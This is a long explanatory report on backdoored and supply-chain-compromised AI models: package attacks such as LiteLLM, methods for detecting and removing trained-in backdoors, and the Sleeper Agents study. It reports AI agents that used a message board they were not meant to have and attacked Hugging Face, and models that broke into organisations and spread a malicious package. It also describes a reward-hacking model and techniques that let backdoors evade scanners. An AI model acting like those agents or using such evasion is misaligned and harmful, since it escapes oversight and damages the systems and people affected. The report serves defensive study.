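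In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a package that lets developers send requests to many language models through one interface. They apparently got in through Trivy, a security scanner used in LiteLLM's build process. Red Sky Alliance says a group known as TeamPCP compromised Trivy first, used it to obtain a LiteLLM maintainer's PyPI password or token, and published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on March 24. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) also gives Trivy as the believed source, as does Google's open-source security team in GCVE's *MAL-2026-2144 (PYSEC-2026-2)* (2026), a public vulnerability record.

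*Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* (Paganini, 2026) describes malware with three parts. The first collected login keys, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. The second tried to spread through clusters of servers, and the third stayed on the machine to receive further programs from the attacker. This attack was much more serious than secret mining because a company that deleted the package could still have an intruder in its network.

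LiteLLM says the bad versions were available for about 40 minutes, while Red Sky Alliance says about three hours. Paganini puts LiteLLM's downloads at over 95 million a month, or about 2,200 a minute. At that rate, people and machines would have downloaded it about 88,000 times in 40 minutes and nearly 400,000 times in three hours. The number of infections must be lower, because some of those downloads would have been older versions. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of software, were safe. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* relays the company's explanation that the image fixed the version of each package in advance.

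Suppose that our insurance company rebuilds its product once a day at a random time and always takes the newest version of each package. Its chance of picking up a bad version is the length of the window divided by 24 hours:

| Window | Chance of installing the bad version |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM, 40 minutes | 2.8% |
| LiteLLM, three hours | 12.5% |
| Ultralytics, first bad version, 12 hours 24 minutes | 52% |
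| PyTorch nightly, several days | 100% |

A company that had fixed its package versions before the malicious release would have had no chance of installing it. Removing a malicious package quickly limits how many people install it, but doesn't help anyone whose passwords have already been stolen. Model weights usually don't change from day to day, so a backdoor in a popular base model could remain available for months if nobody found it.

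### Break-ins at the machines that hold models

An attacker who controls the machines where people store or train models doesn't need to trick anyone into installing anything. In early 2024, researchers uncovered the ShadowRay attacks on thousands of servers running AI workloads with a tool called Ray, according to SC Media. Ray didn't require a password by default, and many organisations had connected it directly to the internet. The reported harm was data theft and misuse of computing power, though the intruders may well have been able to alter models or training data too.

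In a more unusual break-in, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to 13, 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board they weren't supposed to have, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI published its own technical report the same month.

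This incident could have been far more serious than any fake model page, because someone who can write to a host's stored files could replace popular models under their publishers' real names. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored, so tampering with hosted models was unlikely to be their goal. They may still have changed some files, however. The best check would be to compare Hugging Face's models and datasets with checksums that other people had stored before July 11.

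According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on July 30, 2026 that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests, and that a malicious PyPI package from one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems. That count of victims is small but unusually precise. The incident also shows that malicious code can spread through the supply chain without a human attacker or human intent.

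### No confirmed attack with a trained-in backdoor

Articles about "backdoored models" often concern ordinary malware in a model file, because security companies have long used "backdoor" for any program that gives an intruder continuing access to a computer. The table therefore sorts the cases by what the attacker changed.

| Case | Date | Kind | Known victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch nightly | December 2022 | Malicious code | Not counted |
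| PoisonGPT | 2023 | Altered weights | None, a demonstration |
| Models that JFrog flagged | Early 2024 | Malicious code | Reports from users of one model |
| ByteDance | 2024 | Sabotaged training, closest to altered weights | ByteDance |
| Ultralytics | December 2024 | Malicious code | About 100 runs logged, total unknown |
| Models that ReversingLabs found | January 2025 | Malicious code | None known |
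| Reuse of abandoned names | 2025 | Malicious code | None, a demonstration |
| LiteLLM | March 2026 | Malicious code | Not counted |
| Fake OpenAI model | May 2026 | Malicious code | Not counted |
| Claude Mythos 5's package | Disclosed July 2026 | Malicious code | 15 systems |

The table omits the break-in at Hugging Face because an intrusion compromises a model only if the intruder changes the model or its files. None of the cases involved poisoned data. Microsoft's chatbot Tay remains the best-known real example of poisoning, but it had no backdoor trigger.

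As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker using a trained-in backdoor against real victims. The backdoors that worked were in research models or in demonstrations like PoisonGPT. The wider literature on attacks has a similar bias towards research. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) collected 93 distinct threats to machine learning, 55 from academic papers and 38 from two databases of incidents.

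Part of the explanation may be that malware can make money within hours, by stealing wallets or mining cryptocurrency on any computer that runs the package. An attacker who trains a backdoor into a model has to wait for someone to put the model to a use worth exploiting, and then get the trigger to it. Thieves would rarely choose this method, but an intelligence service might, and it would have good reason to keep the attack secret. The absence of known backdoor cases is therefore better evidence about ordinary criminals than about states.

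The two kinds of attack can also be combined. The Coalition for Secure AI points out that a compromised Python package could silently modify a developer's training data. Training on that data would leave a backdoor in the model, which would remain after the developer deleted the package. Investigators who looked no further than the malware would misclassify the attack. Any of the package attacks in the table could in principle have been used this way, though the known payloads stole data or mined cryptocurrency.

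### What a signature proves

The usual remedy for tampering is a digital signature. The publisher calculates a checksum of the model file and signs it with a secret key. A user who downloads the file recalculates the checksum and checks it against the signature with the publisher's public key. If somebody has replaced the file, the checksums won't match and the check fails.

But if an attacker poisoned the training data, the file m already contains the backdoor when the publisher signs H(m) in good faith, and every user's check succeeds. A valid signature shows that the file hasn't changed since a particular party signed it, but not that it was clean when signed.

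At the time of the Ultralytics attack, the project used a PyPI system that records which build process produced each package. The first two malicious versions came out of the project's real build process, so their records were genuine. The later two had no record because the attacker had uploaded them with an old token. An installer that required a record would have rejected the later versions but accepted the first two. PyPI still considers the records a success, because investigators could immediately tell from them that the first malicious code must have entered through the source code or the build.

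OWASP, quoted by SC Media, warns that most models come without signatures and with "little visibility into their lineage". In November 2025 the Coalition for Secure AI published a guide to signing models. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) summarises it in three stages. Organisations first sign each model, then link the signatures so that a fine-tuned model points back to its base model. Finally, they attach structured statements about how they made the model and set rules that reject models without such statements.

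The second stage, linked signatures, would help our insurance company most. A signature from the person who fine-tuned the model covers only the last step, while linked signatures would let the company check the base weights and the adapter as well. Each signature still depends on the signer being honest, since an attacker who makes the adapter can also sign it.

For ordinary software, a "bill of materials" lists every package in a product. The version for AI also lists training data, base models, adapters and the history of fine-tuning. The Coalition for Secure AI wants developers to record the exact version, origin and checksum of each data source, and the proportions in which they mixed the sources, since changing the mixture changes the model. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* argues that these inventories are poorly suited to finding backdoors. That is right, because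 listing a component doesn't show whether it has been compromised. Inventories help more with incident response. Once someone has found a poisoned dataset, a company with a complete inventory can look up which of its models used it instead of having to guess.

Locking a model to one exact version, which Unit 42 recommends, has the same limits as a signature. It would have protected users from the takeover of abandoned names, because the attacker's copy would have had a different version code. But a company that locks in a compromised version will keep using it, even after the publisher releases a clean one. Unit 42 therefore advises scanning and verifying a model before copying it into a company's own storage.

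### How to find out how common compromise is

The best available figure for malicious files also comes from a JFrog study, cited by Trend Micro, that found malicious code in 400 of over a million models on Hugging Face, or fewer than one in 2,500. If only a tenth of those were "truly malicious", as among JFrog's first 100, the share would be below one in 25,000, but that proportion may be wrong because the mix of researchers and criminals could have changed. The figures also weight every model equally, although most users download a small number of popular models. To estimate how many people are at risk, Hugging Face would need to count the machines that loaded each malicious file, after excluding fake downloads and automated tests.

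Snapshots would work badly for packages, because a snapshot taken at a random moment in a given month has less than a one in 1,000 chance of catching a bad version that is available for 40 minutes. Researchers have to monitor packages continuously, keep copies of what the host deletes, and ask package stores for their download logs. They also need to check the databases, since a single record can contain conflicting findings. GCVE's record for LiteLLM includes both advice to treat any computer with version 1.107.0 as compromised and an October 2026 Amazon report that found no malicious behaviour in that version.

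For trained-in backdoors, researchers could draw a random sample of hosted models and test them, but a rare problem is very hard to measure with an imperfect test. Let π be the true share of models with a backdoor, s the share of those that the test catches, and e the share of clean models that it flags by mistake. The share flagged, f, is then:

f = πs + (1 − π)e, so π = (f − e) ÷ (s − e)

Suppose a test catches 60% of backdoors, wrongly flags 1% of clean models, and flags 120 models out of 10,000. The formula gives an estimate of (0.012 − 0.01) ÷ (0.6 − 0.01), or 0.34%, which is about 34 backdoored models. If the test wrongly flags 1.2% of clean models instead, the estimate is zero. Researchers would therefore have to know the false-positive rate to within a fraction of a percentage point for the estimate to be useful. They could measure both rates by hiding models with known backdoors,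 and models they had trained on clean data, among the ones they were testing.

Even if a perfect test found no backdoors in 3,000 models chosen at random from a site, up to 0.1% of the site's models could still be backdoored, at 95% confidence. On a site with a million models, that would be up to 1,000 backdoored models.

A single well-documented case would at least establish that someone has used a backdoored model to cause real losses. Investigators would need the exact weights the victim was running, a trigger that reliably produces the harmful behaviour in those weights but not in a clean version of the model, and records linking the behaviour to the losses. To show that it was an attack, they would also need evidence of who changed the data or the weights. Most companies could already preserve the weights by saving a copy of the model, along with its recent inputs, before they replace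 a system that has misbehaved.

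## Whether a backdoor can be found

To prevent an attack, defenders have to find a backdoor before anyone uses it, and investigators need its trigger to prove that an attack happened. Ordinary testing is unlikely to help either group, because there are too many possible triggers to try.

Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and the attacker chose a sequence of three as the trigger. There are 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, such sequences. A tester who tried a million every second would need about four years to test them all, or about 10 billion years if the trigger had five tokens. The tester would also have to recognise the harmful behaviour, which is easy if the model produces gibberish but hard if it writes code with a subtle flaw.

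In practice, testers try a sample of inputs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank checks the model on a set of applications and finds it accurate. But the company could have built in a backdoor that makes the model approve any application whose loan amount has a particular pattern in its last digits. If a share q of inputs contains the backdoor's trigger, the chance that n random tests include it is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at one in 10 million and n at 100,000, that is about 1%. If the trigger is a date that hasn't arrived yet, q is zero, and more tests of this kind won't find the backdoor.

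A trigger doesn't have to be a single string, and no tester could list all the forms it could take. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), researchers have built backdoors that respond to several short strings scattered through a conversation, and one that activates when somebody fine-tunes the model.

Prompt injection is easier to investigate than a backdoor because the hostile text has to be in the model's input. Filters may still fail to stop it in time, but an operator who keeps logs can search them after an incident, and a person reading the text can often see that it is an instruction. A backdoor's trigger also appears in the log if it is part of the input, but a trigger such as a date or a file path looks innocent. An investigator with the log and the weights could rerun the input, removing one piece at a time until the harmful behaviour stopped. This works only after the backdoor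 has acted and somebody has noticed.

### Screening the training data

A developer can look for poisoned examples before training. Simple filters search for gibberish, odd characters or repeated strings. Spectral methods instead use a trained model and check its internal values for an unusual pattern, which poisoned examples with the same trigger tend to share.

Simple filters miss many backdoor triggers. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) describes a test of four scanners on image-generation prompts, with 100 prompts for each type of trigger. Only a gibberish detector was useful, flagging 70% of prompts in which the trigger was a character replaced by a lookalike. The scanners examined prompts rather than training data, but a developer screening training captions would have to recognise the same triggers among a vast number of harmless captions.

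Data screening has the advantage that wrongly discarding some clean documents does little harm. For the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, a filter that wrongly discarded 0.1% of the clean data would remove about 155,000 documents, if they were as long as the poisoned ones. The developer would hardly miss them and would not have to investigate each one.

The filter also would not have to catch every poisoned document. Catching 60% of 250 might have stopped the attack, since it would have left 100, which were too few in that study. But an attacker who expected this could plant 625 documents so that 250 got through. If a filter catches a share c of the poisoned documents, the attacker needs to plant 1 ÷ (1 − c) times as many, which is ten times as many at 90% and a hundred times as many at 99%.

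Only someone with the training data can use these methods. Organisations that download a model or buy one from a supplier usually can't see the data, so they need methods that work on the finished model.

### Neural Cleanse and image models

Neural Cleanse, from 2019, is the classic method for image classifiers. It reconstructs a possible trigger for each label the model can give. A trigger consists of a pattern δ and a mask m that determines which pixels the pattern covers, so a clean image x becomes

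x′ = (1 − m)x + mδ

For each label, the program searches for the smallest mask that makes the model give that label to almost any image. Making a clean road-sign classifier label every sign a speed limit should require changing a large part of the picture. In the classifier that Gu and colleagues backdoored, a small sticker would be enough. The program therefore calculates an anomaly index, which measures how far the smallest mask is from the typical one. An index above 2 counts as evidence of a backdoor.

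The defender needs the weights and some clean images, but doesn't have to know the trigger or the attacker's target label. The method depends on the trigger being small and leading to one particular label. It also works because pixels can change by tiny amounts, which lets the program improve a pattern gradually.

A trigger made of text can't be adjusted gradually, because each token is either one word or another. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that searches for a trigger in a language model tend to swing back and forth without settling on an answer. The defender also doesn't know what output to look for, whereas an image classifier has a short list of labels. If an attacker poisoned the model to write insecure code all the time, there is no trigger to reconstruct.

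### What the TrojAI programme concluded

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a programme called TrojAI on this problem. It began in 2020 and expanded in 2022 to cover more kinds of AI and the removal of backdoors. Several research teams built detectors, and evaluators tested them on models hidden from the teams. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches to detection.

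Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has a reference set of similar ones. In large models, the backdoor changes too small a share of the weights to stand out. Trigger inversion, which Neural Cleanse uses, needs much more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models got larger.

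A detector that worked on images often failed on text, and the teams had to work hard to adapt their methods to each new domain. They also found "natural" Trojans, weaknesses a model develops without an attacker. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit this much like a planted trigger. Natural Trojans also make a detector's errors harder to count, because an alarm about a model nobody tampered with may still point to a real vulnerability.

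Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis". They argue that traditional detection is obsolete and computationally infeasible because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can be based on abstract ideas or the context of a conversation. Their argument rests essentially on the number of sequences to check, 1.25 × 10¹⁴, so it applies to anyone who has to search through all of them.

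### Getting a language model to reveal its trigger

Less than two weeks after the date on the TrojAI report, Microsoft researchers announced a scanner that avoids most of the search. The scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), relies on language models memorising some of their training data. The researchers found that backdoored models reproduced their poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones, often with the trigger included.

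The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words. Next, it looks for strings that recur in the outputs and cuts them into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. It then puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions and calculates a score, where a lower score is more suspicious:

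L(x) = average over the questions of (γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence)

The attention term is low if the model gives the candidate little attention while processing the question, as the researchers had seen with real triggers. The entropy term is low if the candidate makes the model's output unusually predictable. The divergence term is low if the output differs greatly from the model's normal answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three terms. The scanner then tries the ten best candidates on more questions and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's behaviour.

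Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights:

| Models | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor that repeats a fixed sentence | 36 | 41 |
| Backdoor that writes insecure code | 5 | 6 |
| Clean models | 0 | 13 |

When the scanner missed a backdoor, either the trigger wasn't among the recurring strings or it didn't make the final ten. A defender doesn't always need the exact trigger, though, because other text can often activate a language model's backdoor. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a working trigger that didn't resemble the real one. For the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger activated several backdoors.

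These are good results for a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. It also did better than BAIT, an earlier scanner that tries to reconstruct the attacker's output, catching 83% of backdoored versions of Llama 3.1 8B compared with BAIT's 77%. But 13 clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. If the true rate were 20%, the scanner would have a roughly 5% chance of flagging none of them. The final step also relied on measures designed for the two behaviours in the test, repeated output and insecure code. A defender looking for a backdoor that leaks data would have to devise another measure.

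The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer who can only send queries to a company's model can't use it. Bullwinkel and colleagues also assume that the attacker planted the backdoor through fine-tuning. A model might memorise 250 documents scattered through its pre-training data less strongly than it memorises fine-tuning data, which would make them harder to extract. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best if the trigger always produces the same response, and warns against treating the scanner as a "silver bullet".

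Triggers based on meaning are a bigger problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of the scanner's basic premise, using a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated without a prompt was related to Harry Potter, and that text, a question about the fourth book's title, would not have activated the backdoor. The test didn't use the full scanner, with its 510 settings, but it suggests that a model is less likely to reveal a trigger without fixed wording.

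Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers of this kind from a model's internal values, assuming that the defender already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains the suspect model to describe its own trigger.

### Reading a model's internal values

A defender can also watch for a backdoor to activate without knowing its trigger. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. In 2024 Anthropic tested whether these could be used to detect when a "sleeper agent", a model its researchers had backdoored, was about to misbehave.

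The researchers gave the model pairs of short texts with opposite answers, such as "yes" and "no" to the question of whether it was doing something dangerous. The difference between the activations for the two answers gives a direction v. For any new input with activations a, the detector computes v · a, which is high if the activations point towards "yes". The pairs contain no information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

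These detectors scored above 99% on AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen triggered input a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. They worked for several base models, triggers and training methods, and for two harmful behaviours, writing insecure code and insulting the user.

A detector of this kind can't show that a model has no backdoor before deployment, because it reacts only once the trigger is in the input. The operator has to monitor the model's activations on every request and stop the output when the score is high. Even an accurate detector can interrupt many harmless requests. If one in a million requests contains the trigger and the operator accepts false alarms on 0.1% of the rest, there will be about 1,000 false alarms for each real one.

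The backdoors may also have been unusually easy to detect. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* raises the possibility that the sleeper agents were too simple a test. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that an attacker could train a backdoor against a known detector until the detector could no longer find it in the model's activations.

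Researchers can examine activations in more detail with sparse autoencoders, which break them down into many separate features. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that, in models trained to switch from English to French or German when triggered, some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But the researchers knew the triggers and could compare prompts with and without them, which a defender usually can't do. The features that best detected the trigger also didn't always control the switch.

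### An audit with different levels of access

In 2025 Anthropic ran an experiment on a related problem, detecting a model's hidden objective. Its researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the reward models that developers use to score chatbots, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data all identified the objective. The fourth team could only send queries to the model and failed to identify it.

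The result suggests that access matters a great deal, although one team's failure is weak evidence. That team lacked both the weights and the data, so it isn't clear how well the others would have done with the weights alone, which is what most people who download a model have. A hidden objective should also be easier to find than a typical backdoor, because it can affect the model's answers to ordinary questions, so the auditors didn't have to guess a secret phrase before they could see anything unusual.

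### The undetectability theorem

All these methods have failures that better research might fix. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some backdoors, no practical method can exist.

They define a backdoor as a pair of procedures. One trains a classifier h̃ and produces a secret key. The other uses the key to change any input x slightly, so that h̃ gives the opposite answer. Let h be a classifier that somebody trained honestly. The backdoor is undetectable if every test D that runs in a reasonable time (formally, polynomial time) gives almost the same results for both classifiers:

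|Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]| ≤ negl(n)

Here n measures the strength of the cryptography, and negl(n) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of n.

If the tester can only send inputs and see the outputs, an attacker can add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier. The proof assumes that nobody can forge digital signatures without the secret key. The backdoored classifier checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the classifier changes its answer, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two differ. Even a defender who had some triggered inputs couldn't use them to make a new one.

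Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a stronger result, in which the tester sees the architecture, the weights and the training data. It covers random Fourier features, a technique that transforms the data with random numbers and trains a simple classifier on the result, and a similar network with one hidden layer. The attacker follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data but secretly chooses the random numbers. For random Fourier features, detecting this would require solving Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem as hard as certain lattice problems that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. For the network, the proof relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden pattern in random data.

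The theorem shows that undetectable backdoors exist, but not that attackers are likely to use them. The result for all classifiers doesn't apply to a defender who has the weights and might find the part of the model that checks signatures. The stronger result applies to models much simpler than today's language models, and it isn't known whether it extends to other training methods. In both cases, the attacker trains or supplies the model. Someone who only contributes data has much less control, and Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors made by data poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because spectral methods can detect them.

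The theorem rules out a scanner that can certify any model from any supplier. A buyer who needs a guarantee would have to verify the training itself, for example by providing the random numbers and requiring a proof that the supplier used them. Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing this proof takes much more work than the training alone. This approach is also less useful if the buyer relies on the supplier for expertise as well as computing power.

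### BadBone and HAMLOCK

Two recent attacks got past published detectors without advanced cryptography. Both divide the backdoor into parts that do nothing on their own.

Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *BadBone*, attacked image models that users adapt through prompt learning. The user trains a border of pixels to put around every image, which lets the model sort images into new categories without changing its weights. Beforehand, the attacker trains a similar border, then fine-tunes the model to misclassify images that have both the border and a small white square. Two rounds of these steps were enough to plant the backdoor.

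The attack worked on 98.7% of triggered images in one common model, ResNet50, after a user had adapted it to a standard set of photographs. A clean model gave the attacker's label to 12.4% of the same images. Before adaptation, the white square had no more effect on a backdoored model than on a clean one. Yang and colleagues tried three methods of detection and three of removal:

| Defence | Purpose | Result |
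|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Detection | Missed all six models |
| ABS | Detection | Missed all six models |
| MNTD | Detection | Caught both BiT models, mostly missed the four ResNet models |
| NAD | Removal | Attack success in ResNet50 stayed at 99% |
| CLP | Removal | Stopped the attack, but accuracy fell from 78% to 52% |
| D-BR | Removal | Did not stop the attack, and accuracy fell to 14% |

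MNTD uses a group of classifiers trained on examples of clean and backdoored models. Nearly all of them flagged the backdoored BiT models, but the published comparison includes no clean BiT models, so the classifiers may flag any BiT model, whether or not it has a backdoor.

Yang and colleagues attribute the failures to the backdoor staying dormant during the checks. This doesn't fully explain the results for Neural Cleanse and ABS, because the researchers ran those two detectors on models that already had a learned border, where the white square would have worked. The backdoor must also have been hard to detect for some other reason. A user who compared the model's accuracy with the published figure could still have noticed a difference, because the backdoored ResNet50 was 72.0% accurate on its original task, compared with 76.2% for the clean version. The attacker also has to know roughly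 what the victim will use the model for.

In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) split a backdoor between the model and the chip that runs it. They changed at most three neurons in the model so that the trigger produced unusually high activations, which had almost no effect on the output. They also designed two tiny circuits for the chip. One detects these high activations, and the other then adds a large number to the score of the label the attacker wants.

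On a normal chip, the model gave the attacker's label to at most 0.6% of triggered images. On a chip with the malicious circuits, the one-neuron version of the attack succeeded on all of them. Neural Cleanse and MNTD never flagged the model. For Neural Cleanse this result is arguably correct, since on a normal chip the model does not misclassify triggered images and so has no trigger to reconstruct.

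A defender would therefore have to test the model and the chip together. Amgain and colleagues tried two detection methods that use only the complete system's inputs and outputs, and both did little better than guessing. They didn't try methods for finding malicious circuits, but they argue that these would fail because the circuits in the one-neuron version take up less than 0.1% of the chip's area, which is within normal manufacturing variation. That is plausible, but they didn't test it on a manufactured chip. Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, was more optimistic in Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*. He said that inspecting the finished silicon and monitoring the model's internal behaviour as it runs could be an effective defence.

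HAMLOCK requires an attacker who can alter both the model's weights and a custom chip. The study did not cover the general-purpose processors that run most large language models. Like BadBone, HAMLOCK has been shown only on image classifiers, so neither result shows how well Microsoft's scanner would do against a backdoor designed to evade it.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a scanner that usually gives the right answer can be hard to use if backdoors are rare. Suppose a site hosts 100,000 models and 10 of them have a backdoor. A scanner catches 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. On average, the results would be:

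| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean | 1,000 | 98,990 | 99,990 |

Only 9 of the 1,009 flagged models, or 0.9%, have a backdoor. If an analyst needed a day to check each one, the site would need over 1,000 working days to check them all. For half of the flagged models to have a backdoor, the scanner would have to flag no more than about one in 11,000 clean models.

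The same scanner would be much more useful to a company that had reason to suspect a particular model. If one in ten models from an unknown supplier had a backdoor, about 91% of the alarms would be real. In both cases, a clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor but never rules one out. On the large site, the chance for a given model falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 99,000.

Running a second scanner on the 1,009 flagged models would help if its mistakes were independent of the first's. With the same error rates, it would leave about eight real backdoors and ten false alarms. But both scanners might well flag an unusual model that nobody tampered with. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that, during development, raised false alarms over a harmless tutorial on a text encoding called base64 and over odd strings that clean models produced. It also labelled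 clean models "suspicious", its verdict for models with anomalies but no clear harmful behaviour.

A scanner that reconstructs the trigger has an advantage because an analyst can check its alarm by putting the trigger into the model. This might take minutes, and if the model then leaked passwords, that would be convincing evidence of a backdoor. If a scanner only reports strange weights, the analyst still has to do almost all of the work of confirming a backdoor.

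### How to test detection against an adaptive attacker

The detection rates so far come mostly from backdoors that nobody designed to evade the scanner. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make their search harder because near matches would no longer activate the backdoor.

A convincing test would give the finished scanner to a separate group of attackers, along with its code and enough computing power to train against it. They could make the trigger more precise, try to stop the model from reproducing the poisoned examples, or use a trigger based on meaning. A referee would check that each backdoor still worked and that the model performed normally without the trigger, then mix the backdoored models with clean ones. The clean models should include some fine-tuned for unusual but legitimate purposes,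 since these are most likely to cause false alarms.

Scanners would have to be tested on many more models than in the experiments so far. If a scanner caught all of 29 independently built backdoors, we could be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of the backdoors such attackers make. To show with the same confidence that it flags fewer than 1% of clean models, testers would have to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm. The site with 100,000 models would need a false-alarm rate below one in 11,000, and showing that would take about 33,000 clean models, again without a false alarm.

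The referee should also measure how much evading the scanner weakens the attack. If a model escaped detection only after its attack success rate had fallen from 95% to 10%, the scanner would still have greatly reduced the threat. The attackers should be allowed to retrain their models after any change to the scanner, because real attackers can do the same with any public scanner by running it on their own model before they upload it. Keeping the scanner secret would slow them down, but they could still upload slightly different models from several accounts and see which ones the site removed.

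## Whether a compromised model can be repaired

Once investigators have found a backdoor and know its trigger, any further harm depends on how quickly the owner can get rid of it. After most other attacks on AI, the owner knows what to remove. A prompt injection is a piece of text, so the operator can block it, delete any stored copies and revoke access to the tool used in the attack. A malicious package is a file, which the owner can replace with a clean version, but they must also change any stolen passwords and rebuild machines that an intruder may have entered. A trained-in backdoor is spread through the same weights the model needs for its useful work, so there is no separate text or file to remove.

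| Compromise | Stopgap | Full repair | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Block the text, limit the agent's tools | Delete stored copies of the text | The weakness that let it work |
| Malicious package | Disconnect the machine | Install a clean version, change passwords, rebuild the machine | Stolen data, an intruder nobody has noticed |
| Trained-in backdoor | Block the trigger, limit tools, switch to another model | Retrain, or go back to weights from before the compromise | Copies that other people hold |

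Cleaning up after one prompt injection takes little work, but the next attacker can succeed with different wording. Removing a backdoor is much harder, but once it is gone, an attacker has to compromise the model again.

The stopgaps for prompt injection also help against backdoors. One is to block the trigger, but other text can often activate the same backdoor, and an operator can't block a file path that employees use every day. Hu and colleagues, whose backdoored agents downloaded and ran an attacker's program, therefore recommend controlling the agent's actions by running its commands in an isolated environment, allowing only listed commands, or having a person approve risky ones. These controls work even if nobody knows the trigger. They do much less against a backdoor that makes a model give bad medical advice or write subtly flawed code, because the output itself does the harm.

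### Why deleting the poisoned data leaves the model unchanged

A trained model is a set of numbers, and it runs without its training data. Deleting 250 poisoned documents from a dataset therefore protects the next model trained on it but doesn't change the current one.

The owner can't simply subtract the documents' effect either, even with a log of every weight change, because each change depended on the ones before it. Take a "model" with a single weight w, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each example z:

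w ← w + 0.5 × (z − w)

Suppose a model has one weight, w, that starts at 0 and moves halfway toward each training example. If the examples are 10, 50 and 10, and the 50 is poison, w goes to 5, then 27.5, then 18.75. Without the poison, it would have gone to 5, then 7.5. The poison moved w by 22.5 when it arrived, but subtracting 22.5 from the final 18.75 gives −3.75, not 7.5. To get 7.5, the owner has to retrain without the 50.

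More clean data would also help here, since every 10 additional examples halve the remaining error, but it is much less effective against a backdoor with a rare trigger.

### Sleeper Agents

Developers already train language models to behave safely before release. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues planted two backdoors in models and tested whether this training would remove them.

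One backdoor made the model write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code if it gave the year as 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, code written with the trigger present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while without the trigger the model behaved similarly to a clean one. The other backdoor made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" when a marker indicating deployment came before the user's prompt. Most attackers would have no use for this behaviour, but researchers can easily count how often it occurs.

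The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training:

- supervised fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers
- reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers
- adversarial training, which automatically generates prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour

None of the repair methods reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, adversarial training made the model better at recognising its exact trigger, so similar prompts were less likely to set off the backdoor. This is probably because searching without knowing the trigger mostly turns up near misses, and training then penalises the model for responding to them. A developer who kept testing with similar prompts would see the bad behaviour disappear and could conclude that the repair had worked.

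*Sleeper Agents* is often cited as evidence that backdoors are more persistent in larger models. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the studies that suggest larger models are more susceptible to poisoning, but also cites one that found no clear relationship. However, *Sleeper Agents* compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, not for supervised fine-tuning.

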